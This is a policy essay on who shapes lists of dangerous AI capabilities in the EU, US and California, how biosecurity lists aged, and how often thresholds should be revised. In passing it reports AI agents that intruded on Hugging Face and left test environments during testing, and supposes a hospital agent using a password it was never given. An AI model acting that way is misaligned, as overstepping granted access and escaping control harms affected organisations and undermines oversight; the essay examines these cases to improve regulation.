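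Organisers who invite people they already know tend to hear the same views again. This is a risk in the biosecurity workshops with overlapping participants. Outsiders can find it hard to learn who else is present. The secretary general of the European Writers' Council asked for a full list of participants in the Code's drafting but did not get one. She wrote down the names she saw on the screen and looked them up afterwards to find allies.

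Experts may also depend on the companies whose products they discuss. A researcher who needs a developer's permission to test its next model has some reason to soften criticism of the current one. Similar questions arose about the consultants who helped the AI Office with the Code. One of them, Wavestone, was helping Microsoft introduce its AI assistant in French companies. Another, the Centre for European Policy Studies, had several large technology companies among its paying members. Insiders told the campaigners that the consultants collected questions and reviewed or summarised written comments, which is the stage where an unusual warning is most easily lost. *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code* (Kroet, 2025) reports that the two campaign groups prepared a complaint to the Ombudsman. But Christoph Demmke, a professor of public management whom the groups consulted, said that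 such ties do not automatically amount to a conflict of interest. The campaigners did not show that the consultants had distorted any comment.

Poorer countries are often missing as well. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (ITU, 2025), from the UN agency for telecommunications, finds that many delegations from the Global South lack the money and time for standards work. Their absence matters partly because they know local conditions that others don't. A model might add little to a criminal's chance of successfully attacking a Paris hospital with a full-time security team, but a great deal if the target is a Kampala hospital with old software and no such team. Specialists who know only the Paris hospital could honestly report that the model offers little uplift.

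### Whether a different panel would write a different list

A regulator could test whether the choice of participants matters by giving two differently composed panels the same question and evidence, then comparing their lists. The history of the EU's rules is less direct evidence.

Google and Microsoft asked EU governments to support moving large-scale discrimination from the Code's main list of risks to the optional ones, and Corporate Europe Observatory found that their papers used identical wording. The March 2025 draft of the Code made the change. The timing suggests influence but does not prove it, because the chairs also had a legal reason to confine the main list to risks that come from a model's most advanced capabilities. Civil society groups protested, but the final Code kept discrimination off the main list.

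Weapons, cyber offence, loss of control and manipulation stayed on the main list in every draft, so the mix of participants seems to matter most for borderline harms, where people disagree about whether the harm is severe enough or whether the model causes it. This stability doesn't independently confirm that the four are the right ones, because the AI Office supplied the first proposal and the leading companies already tested for most of them, so nobody had to argue for including them. A danger that none of the participants knew about would also have been missing from every draft.

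SC 42, the international AI standards committee, had inherited a definition of risk that concerns an organisation's own objectives, so a company could have weighed a threat to people's rights against its own profits. An expert who sat on both SC 42 and JTC 21 said that nobody had challenged the definition until JTC 21 had to use it to support a law. JTC 21's more diverse membership may have helped. But its purpose was also different, and the Commission found an international management standard unsuitable partly because of its concept of risk. A committee with the same members as SC 42 might have noticed the problem once it had to write for the AI Act.

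Comparisons between citizens and experts are hard to interpret. The Future Society's *Citizens and Experts Unite* describes how the organization and four partners consulted more than 10,000 citizens and 200 experts before the Paris summit of February 2025. *Consultations ahead of the AI Summit*, published by Make.org, one of the partners, reports that both groups strongly wanted robust governance. That agreement is useful to a politician deciding whether to regulate, but it doesn't help a regulator choose which capability to test for. The consultation was also open to anyone, so the citizens who chose to take part may have been more interested in AI, or more worried about it, than most people.

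The first consultation on the Code produced the same kind of agreement. CEPIC reports that 90% of respondents supported proper data governance and 90% supported designing models to be reliable, fair and secure. Few people would oppose either, so such questions leave little room for groups to disagree.

Differences between groups are clearer when each has to choose its priorities. Pannu and the other biosecurity experts put pandemics first. The specialists in the Delphi study by Saeri and colleagues rated dangerous capabilities and weapons and cyberattacks as the most likely to cause catastrophe. The civil society groups that protested against the March draft focused on discrimination, child abuse images and other rights violations. These priorities reflect the groups' jobs as well as their values, because a biosecurity centre studies pathogens and a children's rights group exists to protect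 children.

The Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit that develops ways for the public to take part in decisions about technology, has had members of the public rank AI risks. A regulator can use such a ranking to learn what people want it to work on first, but before comparing it with an expert list, it needs to check that both groups were asked the same question. In the Delphi study, overreliance on AI ranked far lower when specialists judged severity than when the same specialists named their greatest concerns. If officials had asked specialists about severity and citizens about their greatest concerns, they might have thought the groups disagreed when only the questions differed.

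### A technical matter or a value judgement

Some people regard identifying dangerous capabilities as a technical matter in which consulting more people only adds noise. The Commission made a milder version of this argument when it told the Ombudsman that translating legal requirements into specifications takes "highly technical profiles and industry expertise". Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, who took part in standards work for a long time, says instead that industry has convinced legislators to treat a social issue as a technical one. On this view, which harms count as severe and how much risk is tolerable are value judgements that engineers have no special right to make.

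The technical argument is strong when the question is what a model can do. Suppose 100 people vote on whether a model can cross a hospital network unnoticed. Five know it can, and the rest guess. The majority would be right only about two times in three. The five would do better alone, and a test on a copy of the network would do better still.

But this is an argument for testing rather than for trusting specialists' opinions. Specialists' votes can also add noise when they have to guess. Virologists, for example, greatly overestimated how well novices with chatbots would do in the laboratory trial. Specialists are most useful when they help design the test and explain the result.

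A test does not settle how much danger is acceptable. Suppose specialists establish that releasing a model would raise the yearly chance of a shutdown across several hospitals from 1% to 2%, but would also help software makers repair thousands of flaws. Whether the release is justified depends on how people weigh patients' lives against the benefits, and on who bears the risk. On that question, a security specialist's answer deserves no more weight than a patient's. Raman and colleagues include "an unwelcome alteration of values and societal norms" in their definition of intolerable risk, and although a tester can perhaps measure such an alteration, other people have to judge whether it is unwelcome.

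A regulator also makes a value judgement earlier, when it decides what to test first. One test might halve a 1% yearly chance of an attack that kills 10,000 people. Another might halve the 100 deaths that wrong dosage advice causes every year. Each would save 50 lives a year on average. Specialists can supply these figures, but they cannot prove whether a rare catastrophe is worse than a steady loss. A panel of only security specialists might never notice that it had made this choice.

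The case for wider participation has limits. A regulator need not poll the public on every entry, since almost everyone would call a pandemic severe. People's views on severity also depend on their factual beliefs. Someone who thinks a model can only write essays will not rank cyberattacks highly. Finally, a children's rights group can argue for children's interests, but civil society organisations are not elected to represent the public as politicians are.

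Testers and specialists should therefore establish what a model can do and how likely the harm is. A much wider group should then hear that evidence and advise on how bad the harm would be and how much risk to accept. Both groups need to discuss which tests to run first. Where the facts remain uncertain, the wider group needs to hear the range of estimates as well as the average, because people who accept a 2% risk might refuse one that could be 20%.

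### Quotas, payment and citizens' panels

A quota could guarantee civil society a fixed share of places, but it would first require agreement on how to categorise members. JTC 21 has not even established publicly how many of its members work for industry. A quota also does not give members the time they need to write drafts, and if five people write the text while forty attend, it matters more who those five are. Quotas by gender or nationality, like those on the Scientific Panel, may bring in different experience but do not balance commercial interests.

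Payment deals with the shortage of time more directly. The Commission says that it funds four organisations to take part in European standards work of all kinds. On average they receive the following each year:

- €1.65 million for Small Business Standards;
- €1.37 million for ANEC, which represents consumers;
- €833,000 for ECOS, an environmental group;
- €366,000 for the European Trade Union Confederation.

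The funding seems to have given the four organizations some influence on AI. Small Business Standards leads the working group that handles the standards on risk management and quality management, and the trade union confederation leads a group on inclusiveness. But none of the four can vote on the standards, and the environmental group mostly follows the work. The funding also totals only about €4.2 million across all the products that European standards cover, from toys to medical devices. At least for the entry on cyberattacks, a small grant that lets a hospital technician attend for six months could be better value than funding another general representative.

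Citizens' panels chosen by lot would fill a different gap, because none of the expert committees resembles the population. Oliver Escobar and others have proposed a standing citizens' assembly on AI for the UK, according to the University of Edinburgh's *Informatics researchers contribute to report on shaping the future of AI*. They cite a 2025 survey in which 60% of British adults felt that they had no meaningful input into government decisions on AI. Internationally, Davies's *A Citizens Track on AI Governance* describes a request, submitted to the UN's July 2026 dialogue, for a permanent role for citizens.

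An assembly would be well suited to judging whether a rise from 1% to 2% is tolerable. It would be much worse at finding unknown capabilities, and organisers probably couldn't show a hundred members of the public the details of a bioweapons test. Its members would depend on the experts who briefed them, so the choice of experts would still influence the result. Organisers could reduce this problem by letting specialists who disagree question each other in front of the assembly. They would also have to recruit people such as dialysis patients separately, because a random draw would probably miss them.

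### Declared interests and published reasons

Corporate Europe Observatory wants the EU to apply the rules for its expert groups to the standards committees. The Commission refuses because members of those groups must declare that they have no conflict of interest. On JTC 21, that requirement would exclude the companies that make AI systems, and much of the technical knowledge would go with them. This is a good reason to let people with an interest take part, but it doesn't justify letting them keep that interest secret. Corporate Europe Observatory also asked that consultants name the clients they represent, which they could do while staying on the committee. Readers would then know whether seven similar opinions came from seven companies or from one.

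In her letter of 30 April 2026, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, the European Ombudsman acknowledges the Commission's efforts to include more groups but finds important issues unresolved, especially public access to minutes and participants' names. The Court of Justice has ruled that members of the public may see finished harmonised standards, but has not decided whether they may also see the papers from which committees wrote them. The Commission argues that disclosing drafts and minutes would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC, which sell standards. The Ombudsman's case page, *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* (2025), still showed no outcome in October 2026.

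The most useful single remedy would probably be for a regulator to publish its reasons for rejecting comments. It could publish a table listing each proposed capability, the kind of organisation that proposed it, whether the drafters accepted it, and why. The chairs of the Code had too little time to answer every submission, but many submissions make the same proposal, and a single answer would cover all of them. If such a table had given the legal reason why discrimination was removed, opponents could have challenged that reason directly instead of guessing at Google's influence. The table would also show officials which groups to contact next, such as hospitals if none had made a proposal. Entries for security-sensitive proposals would have to be vaguer, which would make the table less useful for biological risks.

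Some academics would go further and have the Commission issue its own "common specifications" when standards are late, after a more open and participatory process (University of Birmingham, *European technical standard-setting process open to influence by industry players, experts warn*). The Commission told the Ombudsman in February 2026 that it had no such plans at that stage. Having the Commission write the rules would not by itself solve the problem, because it was also in charge when developers got their separate workshops on the Code.

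### The Advisory Forum

The EU's Advisory Forum balances interests more openly than JTC 21 does. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Forum's members elected two co-chairs for two-year terms at their second meeting, on 16 November 2026. Laura Lázaro Cabrera, deputy director of the Center for Democracy and Technology Europe, represents non-commercial views, and Catarina Santos Nunes, an executive at the Portuguese AI analytics company Starkdata, represents commercial ones. Lázaro Cabrera's organisation had signed the protest against the March draft of the Code, so a critic of the drafting now helps lead an official body. The Brussels Times reports that the EU's fundamental rights agency, its cybersecurity agency and the standardisation bodies have permanent places on the Forum.

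Having two co-chairs should make it harder for either side to keep a subject off the agenda. But each co-chair has to speak for people who disagree with one another. A small company that builds on a large developer's model may want the developer to test more, while the developer wants to test less. On the non-commercial side, a university that wants to publish its biological model may disagree with a group that wants to restrict it. The Forum represents organised interests, and the Scientific Panel supplies knowledge. The European Parliament represents the population, but formally it can only object to a harmonised standard after the Commission has listed it, when the main choices have already been made.

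At the November meeting, the AI Office briefed the Forum on new capabilities, incidents and the automation of AI research. The leaders of the Scientific Panel discussed how the panel and the Forum could work together. Forum members also considered AI companions and AI agents as subjects for their advice. If they choose agents, they could ask nurses, hospital technicians and small software firms what they have seen agents do, and pass the reports to the panel. For example, the panel could investigate a report that a hospital agent had used a password it was never given, and issue an alert if the evidence supported the report.

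## How fast lists and thresholds are revised

What the Advisory Forum learns about agents this year may be out of date next year, and so may any list of dangerous capabilities. Biology has the longest record of how such lists become outdated.

### Seven dangerous experiments, 2004 to 2026

In 2001 Australian researchers reported creating a strain of mousepox that killed even vaccinated mice. Some critics feared that papers like this would give terrorists a roadmap. In 2004 a US National Research Council committee chaired by Gerald Fink named seven kinds of experiment that deserved extra scrutiny. The Federation of American Scientists' *Module 1.0* lists them as experiments that would show how to defeat a vaccine; make a pathogen resistant to drugs, more virulent, more transmissible, able to infect new hosts or harder to diagnose; or help turn a biological agent into a weapon.

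A list like this took eight years to enter federal policy. The National Academies' *Dual Use Research of Concern in the Life Sciences* (2017) recounts that the government set up a biosecurity advisory board in 2005, and that by 2012 agencies had asked it to review six worrying manuscripts. Two identified mutations that let H5N1 bird flu spread through the air between mammals. In December 2011 the board unanimously advised against publishing the full methods, and in March 2012 it voted to allow revised versions. The government announced its first policy on such research at the same time. The experts had seen the danger in time, since greater transmissibility had been on the Fink committee's list since 2004, but no funding agency had to act on that list until the controversy over the H5N1 papers led to the policy.

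The 2012 policy also listed seven kinds of experiment. Five closely match the 2004 list, and the other two were making a population more susceptible to a disease and recreating an eradicated pathogen. The policy applied only to research on 15 named pathogens and toxins. According to the National Academies, a new charter in April 2012 removed the advisory board's task of giving guidance on experiments that represented a "novel category" of dual-use research. This took the job of proposing an eighth category away from the experts best placed to do it, within weeks of the policy's adoption.

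Most later changes concerned which pathogens the policy covered and who had to check the research. In 2014 the government gave universities and other research institutions their own oversight duties. After serious safety lapses at several federal laboratories that summer, the government paused funding for some gain-of-function research, which gives an organism new or stronger abilities. Guidance in 2017 recommended reviewing the riskiest projects before funding them. The Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Laboratory Biosafety and Biosecurity* (2024) reports that a new policy in May 2024 replaced the 15 agents with a much longer list, including all 68 then on a separate statutory register. It also notes that many US biosafety rules followed specific events.

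The 2024 policy was due to take effect in May 2025, but the government quickly rescinded it. In July 2025 the National Institutes of Health suspended funding for 40 experiments under a new presidential order. Reason (2025) reports that even critics of gain-of-function research objected to the selection because it included projects on bacteria and fungi that posed minimal risk to the public.

The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, dated 20 July 2026, then dropped the list of pathogens altogether. It bans federal funding for research on any harmful biological agent if the work is likely enough to produce one of seven outcomes and could have "significant negative societal consequences". The seven outcomes are worded almost exactly as they were in 2012. The health department's *Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* describes the change as a focus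 on consequences "rather than a limited list of pathogens".

In *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research* (2026), the virologist Simon Wain-Hobson welcomes the change. He points out that most of the seven categories were already in the Fink report, and argues that no number of lists could cover everything biologists might do. The wording has already proved broad enough to cover one newer worry, mirror organisms, which are hypothetical life forms built from mirror images of natural molecules. A footnote places them under the first outcome, so the government did not need to add an eighth.

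But a researcher could check the old list of 15 names in a minute, whereas she now has to judge whether experts would expect a dangerous outcome with "a non-trivial likelihood". If she fails to recognise and report dangerous work, she could lose federal funding for up to five years. SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026) reports that even some supporters of tighter regulation fear the vague wording will complicate the rules. But lists don't guarantee clarity. The 2024 policy listed both pathogens and outcomes, and when Gillum and Vogel held a two-day workshop on it with 45 biosafety officers, compliance staff and researchers, participants still complained of ambiguous language and a lack of usable guidance.

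Over 22 years, the broad kinds of danger have hardly changed, while the number of named pathogens rose from 15 to at least 68 and then fell to zero. A list of AI capabilities will probably age the same way. A test made of 100 planted flaws may be useless in two years, even though "breaking into computers" will still be a sensible entry in ten.

The 2026 policy leaves out most AI work. It does not ban purely computational research unless a country, institution or person of concern is involved. It directs the White House science office to convene a group to monitor AI and biology, but sets no date for the group to report. The office must review the whole policy at least every four years in consultation with other federal agencies, but it does not have to consult the biosecurity experts whose list of AI capabilities grew out of the previous policy.

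### Who may change the AI rules

| Rule | Who starts a revision | How often | Whom they must consult | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | The AI Office | At least every two years | Signatories, who receive the new text to consider | Each company, by signing the new text or declining |
| EU compute threshold for systemic risk | The European Commission | No fixed interval | Experts named by the member states | The Commission, unless the European Parliament or the Council objects |
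| California's definitions of frontier models and developers | The state's Department of Technology | Every year, first by 1 January 2027 | Stakeholders, including academics, industry, the open-source community and government bodies | The state legislature |

The AI Office does not have to wait two years to revise the Code. The European Commission says the Office may facilitate a formal update in response to new technology, a change in the risks or experience with the Act. Each of these is a trigger for revising the Code's lists, but the Office decides whether it has occurred. The Office may also propose a streamlined update process, which would help because drafting the first Code took eleven months, according to interface's *From Code to Compliance*.

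The European Commission's *Article 51* lets the Commission change the threshold of 10²⁵ operations without a new law and add benchmarks and other indicators to the rules for classifying models. The Commission could use this power to make a cyber test part of the definition of a model with systemic risk. The power lasts for five years from 1 August 2024 under Article 97 of the Act, then renews automatically unless the Parliament or the Council objects. The only fixed date is for a report on how the Commission has used the power, due nine months before the five years end, or about November 2028.

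It is unclear whether the threshold should rise or fall. More efficient training is a reason to lower it. But the Act measures systemic risk against the most advanced models, and because these use more compute each year, there is also a reason to raise it. If the Commission raised the figure to keep up with the leaders, a model that could shut down a hospital in 2026 might no longer meet the presumption in 2028, even though the hospital might still be running the same software. An old model becomes less dangerous only if people fix the weaknesses it could exploit, and a regulator cannot infer whether they have from how fast the leading developers advance.

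### California's first annual review

California has the most frequent deadline of the three. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting any later fine-tuning, and places extra duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. A state-commissioned report on frontier AI called for thresholds that officials could readily update "to avoid ossification" (quoted in BCLP's *From Veto to Victory*). The Institute for Law & AI agreed in its comments on the draft of that report. Its *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2025) warns that numerical thresholds are particularly likely to become obsolete, for instance through distillation, in which a developer trains a small model to imitate a larger one.

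California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.14* requires the Department of Technology to assess the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer" every year, but the department can only recommend changes to the legislature. According to the California Legislature, an earlier bill, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have required a state agency to issue regulations every year to update the definition of a covered model. An intermediate draft of the law that passed would have let the Attorney General update one definition by regulation, but legislators dropped this faster route from the final version.

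For the first round, the California Department of Technology posted an online form with a field for each definition and one for other remarks. Anyone could respond, as an individual or for an organisation, and the department offered information sessions on how to reply. It promised to review only replies that arrived before 1 June 2026. The department may publish replies with the senders' names and asked people to leave out confidential information, so the form is no more likely than a US federal docket to reveal an alarming test result. *Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*, an entry in California's register of agency reports, still showed no filing in early August, almost five months before the report was due.

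The clause does not list civil society among the stakeholders. The word "including" leaves the list open, so a patients' association could fill in the form. The department could meet its legal duty without hearing from one, but it would struggle to explain a report that left out industry.

Some of the other criteria in the clause favour compute over capability. The department must consider whether a developer can tell before training begins that the law will apply, whether this is simple to work out, and whether outsiders can verify it. A developer can forecast its compute, but it can't know a test score until it has a model to test. The department must also take account of similar thresholds in federal guidance, but the White House has not made the details of its 2026 cyber framework public.

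California's annual review concerns which developers the law covers, not the Act's definition of catastrophic risk, in which legislators named dangers such as expert-level help in making biological weapons. The state could therefore update its thresholds every year without reconsidering those dangers.

### The arithmetic of waiting

How much a model's abilities change between two revisions depends on how fast they grow. If some measure of capability doubles every D months and a body revises its list every R months, the measure grows in between by a factor of

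2^(R/D)

The best-known measure of AI capability is the length of task a model can complete, measured by the time a skilled person would need for it. In 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the forecasting group AI Futures each estimated that this length doubles about every four months. At that rate, it doubles six times in two years, a 64-fold increase. If the leading models could complete a one-hour task at one revision, they could complete a 64-hour task, about eight working days, at the next revision two years later. Estimates of the doubling time from other periods range from about three months to about seven.

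| Time between revisions | Doubling every 3 months | Doubling every 4 months | Doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 4 times | 2.8 times | 1.8 times |
| 1 year | 16 times | 8 times | 3.3 times |
| 2 years | 256 times | 64 times | 11 times |
| 4 years | 65,536 times | 4,096 times | 116 times |

The results are very sensitive to the doubling time, D. Shortening D from four months to three raises the increase over two years from 64-fold to 256-fold, so a regulator should treat the figures as rough. METR warned in May 2026 that its measurements of tasks longer than 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks, and nobody should trust the trend to hold for four years.

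The formula also understates how far a list falls behind, because the evidence behind the list is already old when it takes effect. If a revision takes L months, then just before the next version takes effect, models have grown by a factor of 2^((R + L)/D) since the drafters gathered their evidence. With a two-year interval and eleven months of drafting, that is 2^(35/4), or about 430. Finishing the drafting five months sooner would reduce this growth as much as shortening the interval by five months, and would be less work for everyone involved.

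California's review cycle is yearly, but a change could take effect 19 months after comments close. The department stopped taking comments at the end of May 2026. If it reports on 1 January 2027 and the legislature passes a bill that year, the change would normally take effect on 1 January 2028. If the length of tasks that models can complete doubles every four months, it would grow about 27-fold over those 19 months.

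The danger from models need not grow 64-fold in two years, even if the length of the tasks they can complete does. Suppose an attack on a hospital takes a skilled criminal ten hours of unbroken work. A model whose limit rises fivefold, from one hour to five, still cannot carry out the attack, but a model whose limit rises by half, from eight hours to twelve, can. The measure is also based mainly on software tasks, so it provides little evidence about whether a model can help grow a virus in a laboratory. And the danger depends on who can use the model, what its safeguards prevent, and whether the hospital's staff are using a similar model to repair their systems.

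The arithmetic does show how quickly a test or a stated assumption can become outdated. If reviewers cleared an agent because it lost track of its work after an hour, they should expect that reason to stop holding within months, though the entry on the list may not need to change.

### The events of 2026 as a test

The lists can be checked against two sets of events from 2026. The first came in April, when Claude Mythos Preview found thousands of software flaws. The lists already included this capability. President Biden's order had named the automated discovery and exploitation of flaws two and a half years earlier, and every draft of the EU's Code had included cyber offence.

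Anthropic acted first, judging the model's cyber abilities too hazardous for a general release and setting up Project Glasswing to give defenders controlled access. The US government had no agreed threshold until it finished its cyber framework in August. *Before the Next Mythos Moment* (Hersman, 2026) reports that a rushed order had already taken Anthropic's Fable model offline on 12 June. The order also covered Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards. Anthropic disputed the decision, saying the safeguard bypass that triggered it worked only in narrow cases. It restored access on 30 June after reaching an agreement with the government. Hersman calls the episode a "pickup game", in which both sides invented the rules as they went along.

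The list was right, but officials had no review trigger until after they needed one. Anthropic's own decision came in time, though American rules would not have stopped a less careful company from releasing the same model.

The summer's intrusions by OpenAI's and Anthropic's models are a harder test. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reports that experts saw the attack on Hugging Face as illustrating two risks policymakers had long identified, loss of control and cyberattacks. The lists treated these risks separately, but the attack combined them. Biden's order described models that evade human control through deception or obfuscation, but an agent can leave a badly secured test environment without deceiving anyone. In its January 2026 request, CAISI came close to covering this case by asking about agents that pursue the wrong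 objective, but it excluded their use for cyberattacks.

These agents also did their damage during testing, whereas many of the rules assumed that the danger begins when a customer gets the model. California had anticipated harm before release better than most. Its Department of Technology directs developers to a state office that takes reports of critical safety incidents and periodic summaries of catastrophic risks from models they use internally. Such a summary could have warned officials in advance only if the developer had thought of the danger on its own.

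In Europe the powers took effect too late, after the attack on Hugging Face, and the first requests for information went out about six weeks after the attack. Soares quotes the Digital SME Alliance, which represents smaller technology companies, as saying that "Europe's response to it has been silence". That is a little unfair to an office that could not yet investigate, but the office had known for two years when it would get that power.

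Revising the lists more often would have changed little in either case. Their entries already covered most of what happened, and the gaps were in thresholds, legal powers and the assumption that reviews should happen before release. The lists deserve only limited credit for this, because an entry as broad as "cyber offence" would have covered almost any attack on a computer, and cyber is the field where experts had the most tests to learn from. A danger that no list has named would be a better test, but by definition nobody knows where to look for one.

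### Standing panels and interim updates

A regulator that wants to revise faster can keep a permanent group of experts, as the EU has done with its Scientific Panel. This saves months of recruiting for each round. But the American biosecurity board existed for years before the government adopted a list, and then lost the right to give guidance on new categories. A standing panel therefore needs a written power to propose entries, and the regulator needs a deadline for answering. Without a deadline, the regulator can put off an awkward proposal until the next scheduled review.

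Another option is to publish short updates between full reviews. The International AI Safety Report, an evidence review by a large group of experts led by Yoshua Bengio, published full editions in January 2025 and February 2026 and brief updates in October and November 2025. The updates cut the longest gap between publications from about twelve months to under nine. With a doubling every four months, the growth readers could miss fell from about eightfold to between four- and fivefold. The gain is useful but modest, and most of it came from the first update.

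Experts can publish such updates quickly partly because companies don't have to follow them. If the updates were binding, companies would contest the wording and drafting would slow down. A regulator could give the updates some legal effect without this delay by committing to decide, within 60 days of each one, whether its own list needs to change. The regulator would still control its list, but would have to give a reason if it changed nothing.

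When an incident prompts a revision, nobody can dismiss the danger as speculative, but attention goes to whatever has just gone wrong. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI told Soares that regulators should not ignore biological risks and loss of control just because there has been no visible "warning shot". Hersman similarly expects that solutions designed for cyberattacks will not suit the next threat. In biology, the incident that prompts a revision may be an epidemic. The 40 suspended experiments also suggest that officials choose badly under pressure. A near miss, or a test result that contradicts an assumption behind the list, would be a better trigger than a disaster.

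### The costs of revising more often

People who have to follow rules need them to stay the same for a while. American biologists prepared for the 2024 policy, which the government dropped in 2025 and replaced in July 2026. A project that began in 2024 could have fallen under three sets of rules before it finished. Agencies had 180 days, until mid-January 2027, to issue their guidance on the new policy, and potentially dangerous gain-of-function research remains suspended until they have issued it and set up the new reviews.

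An AI developer would face the same problem if the threshold moved while its model was in training. An agency could apply a new threshold only to models whose training starts later, but that would exempt existing dangerous models. It would be better to set separate deadlines for testing and for the duties that follow. When the agency adds an entry to its list, it could require developers to run the new test within weeks, which costs little, and give them a year to change their safeguards unless the result is alarming.

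Frequent revision also exhausts the people who advise on it. Suppose each round takes one person four weeks to read drafts, consult colleagues and write comments. With a revision every six months, that is eight weeks a year. A patients' association with one policy officer would use about 15% of her time, while a developer with ten would use 1.5% of their combined time. The association may stop replying after the second round, and a growing share of the regulator's advice would then come from the companies it regulates. The list of invited organisations would not show this change, because the association would still be on it.

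A regulator can reduce this burden by keeping quick revisions small. A standing panel could add an entry on its own authority for one year, publishing its evidence and asking outsiders a single question about it. The entry would lapse unless a wider annual consultation confirmed it. The patients' association could then take part once a year and skip the quick revisions without losing its say. Experts also find it much easier to add a danger than to remove one, and faster revision makes this problem worse. Automatic expiry counters it. Some entries would lapse by mistake, so the panel should have to explain in writing why it let an entry lapse.
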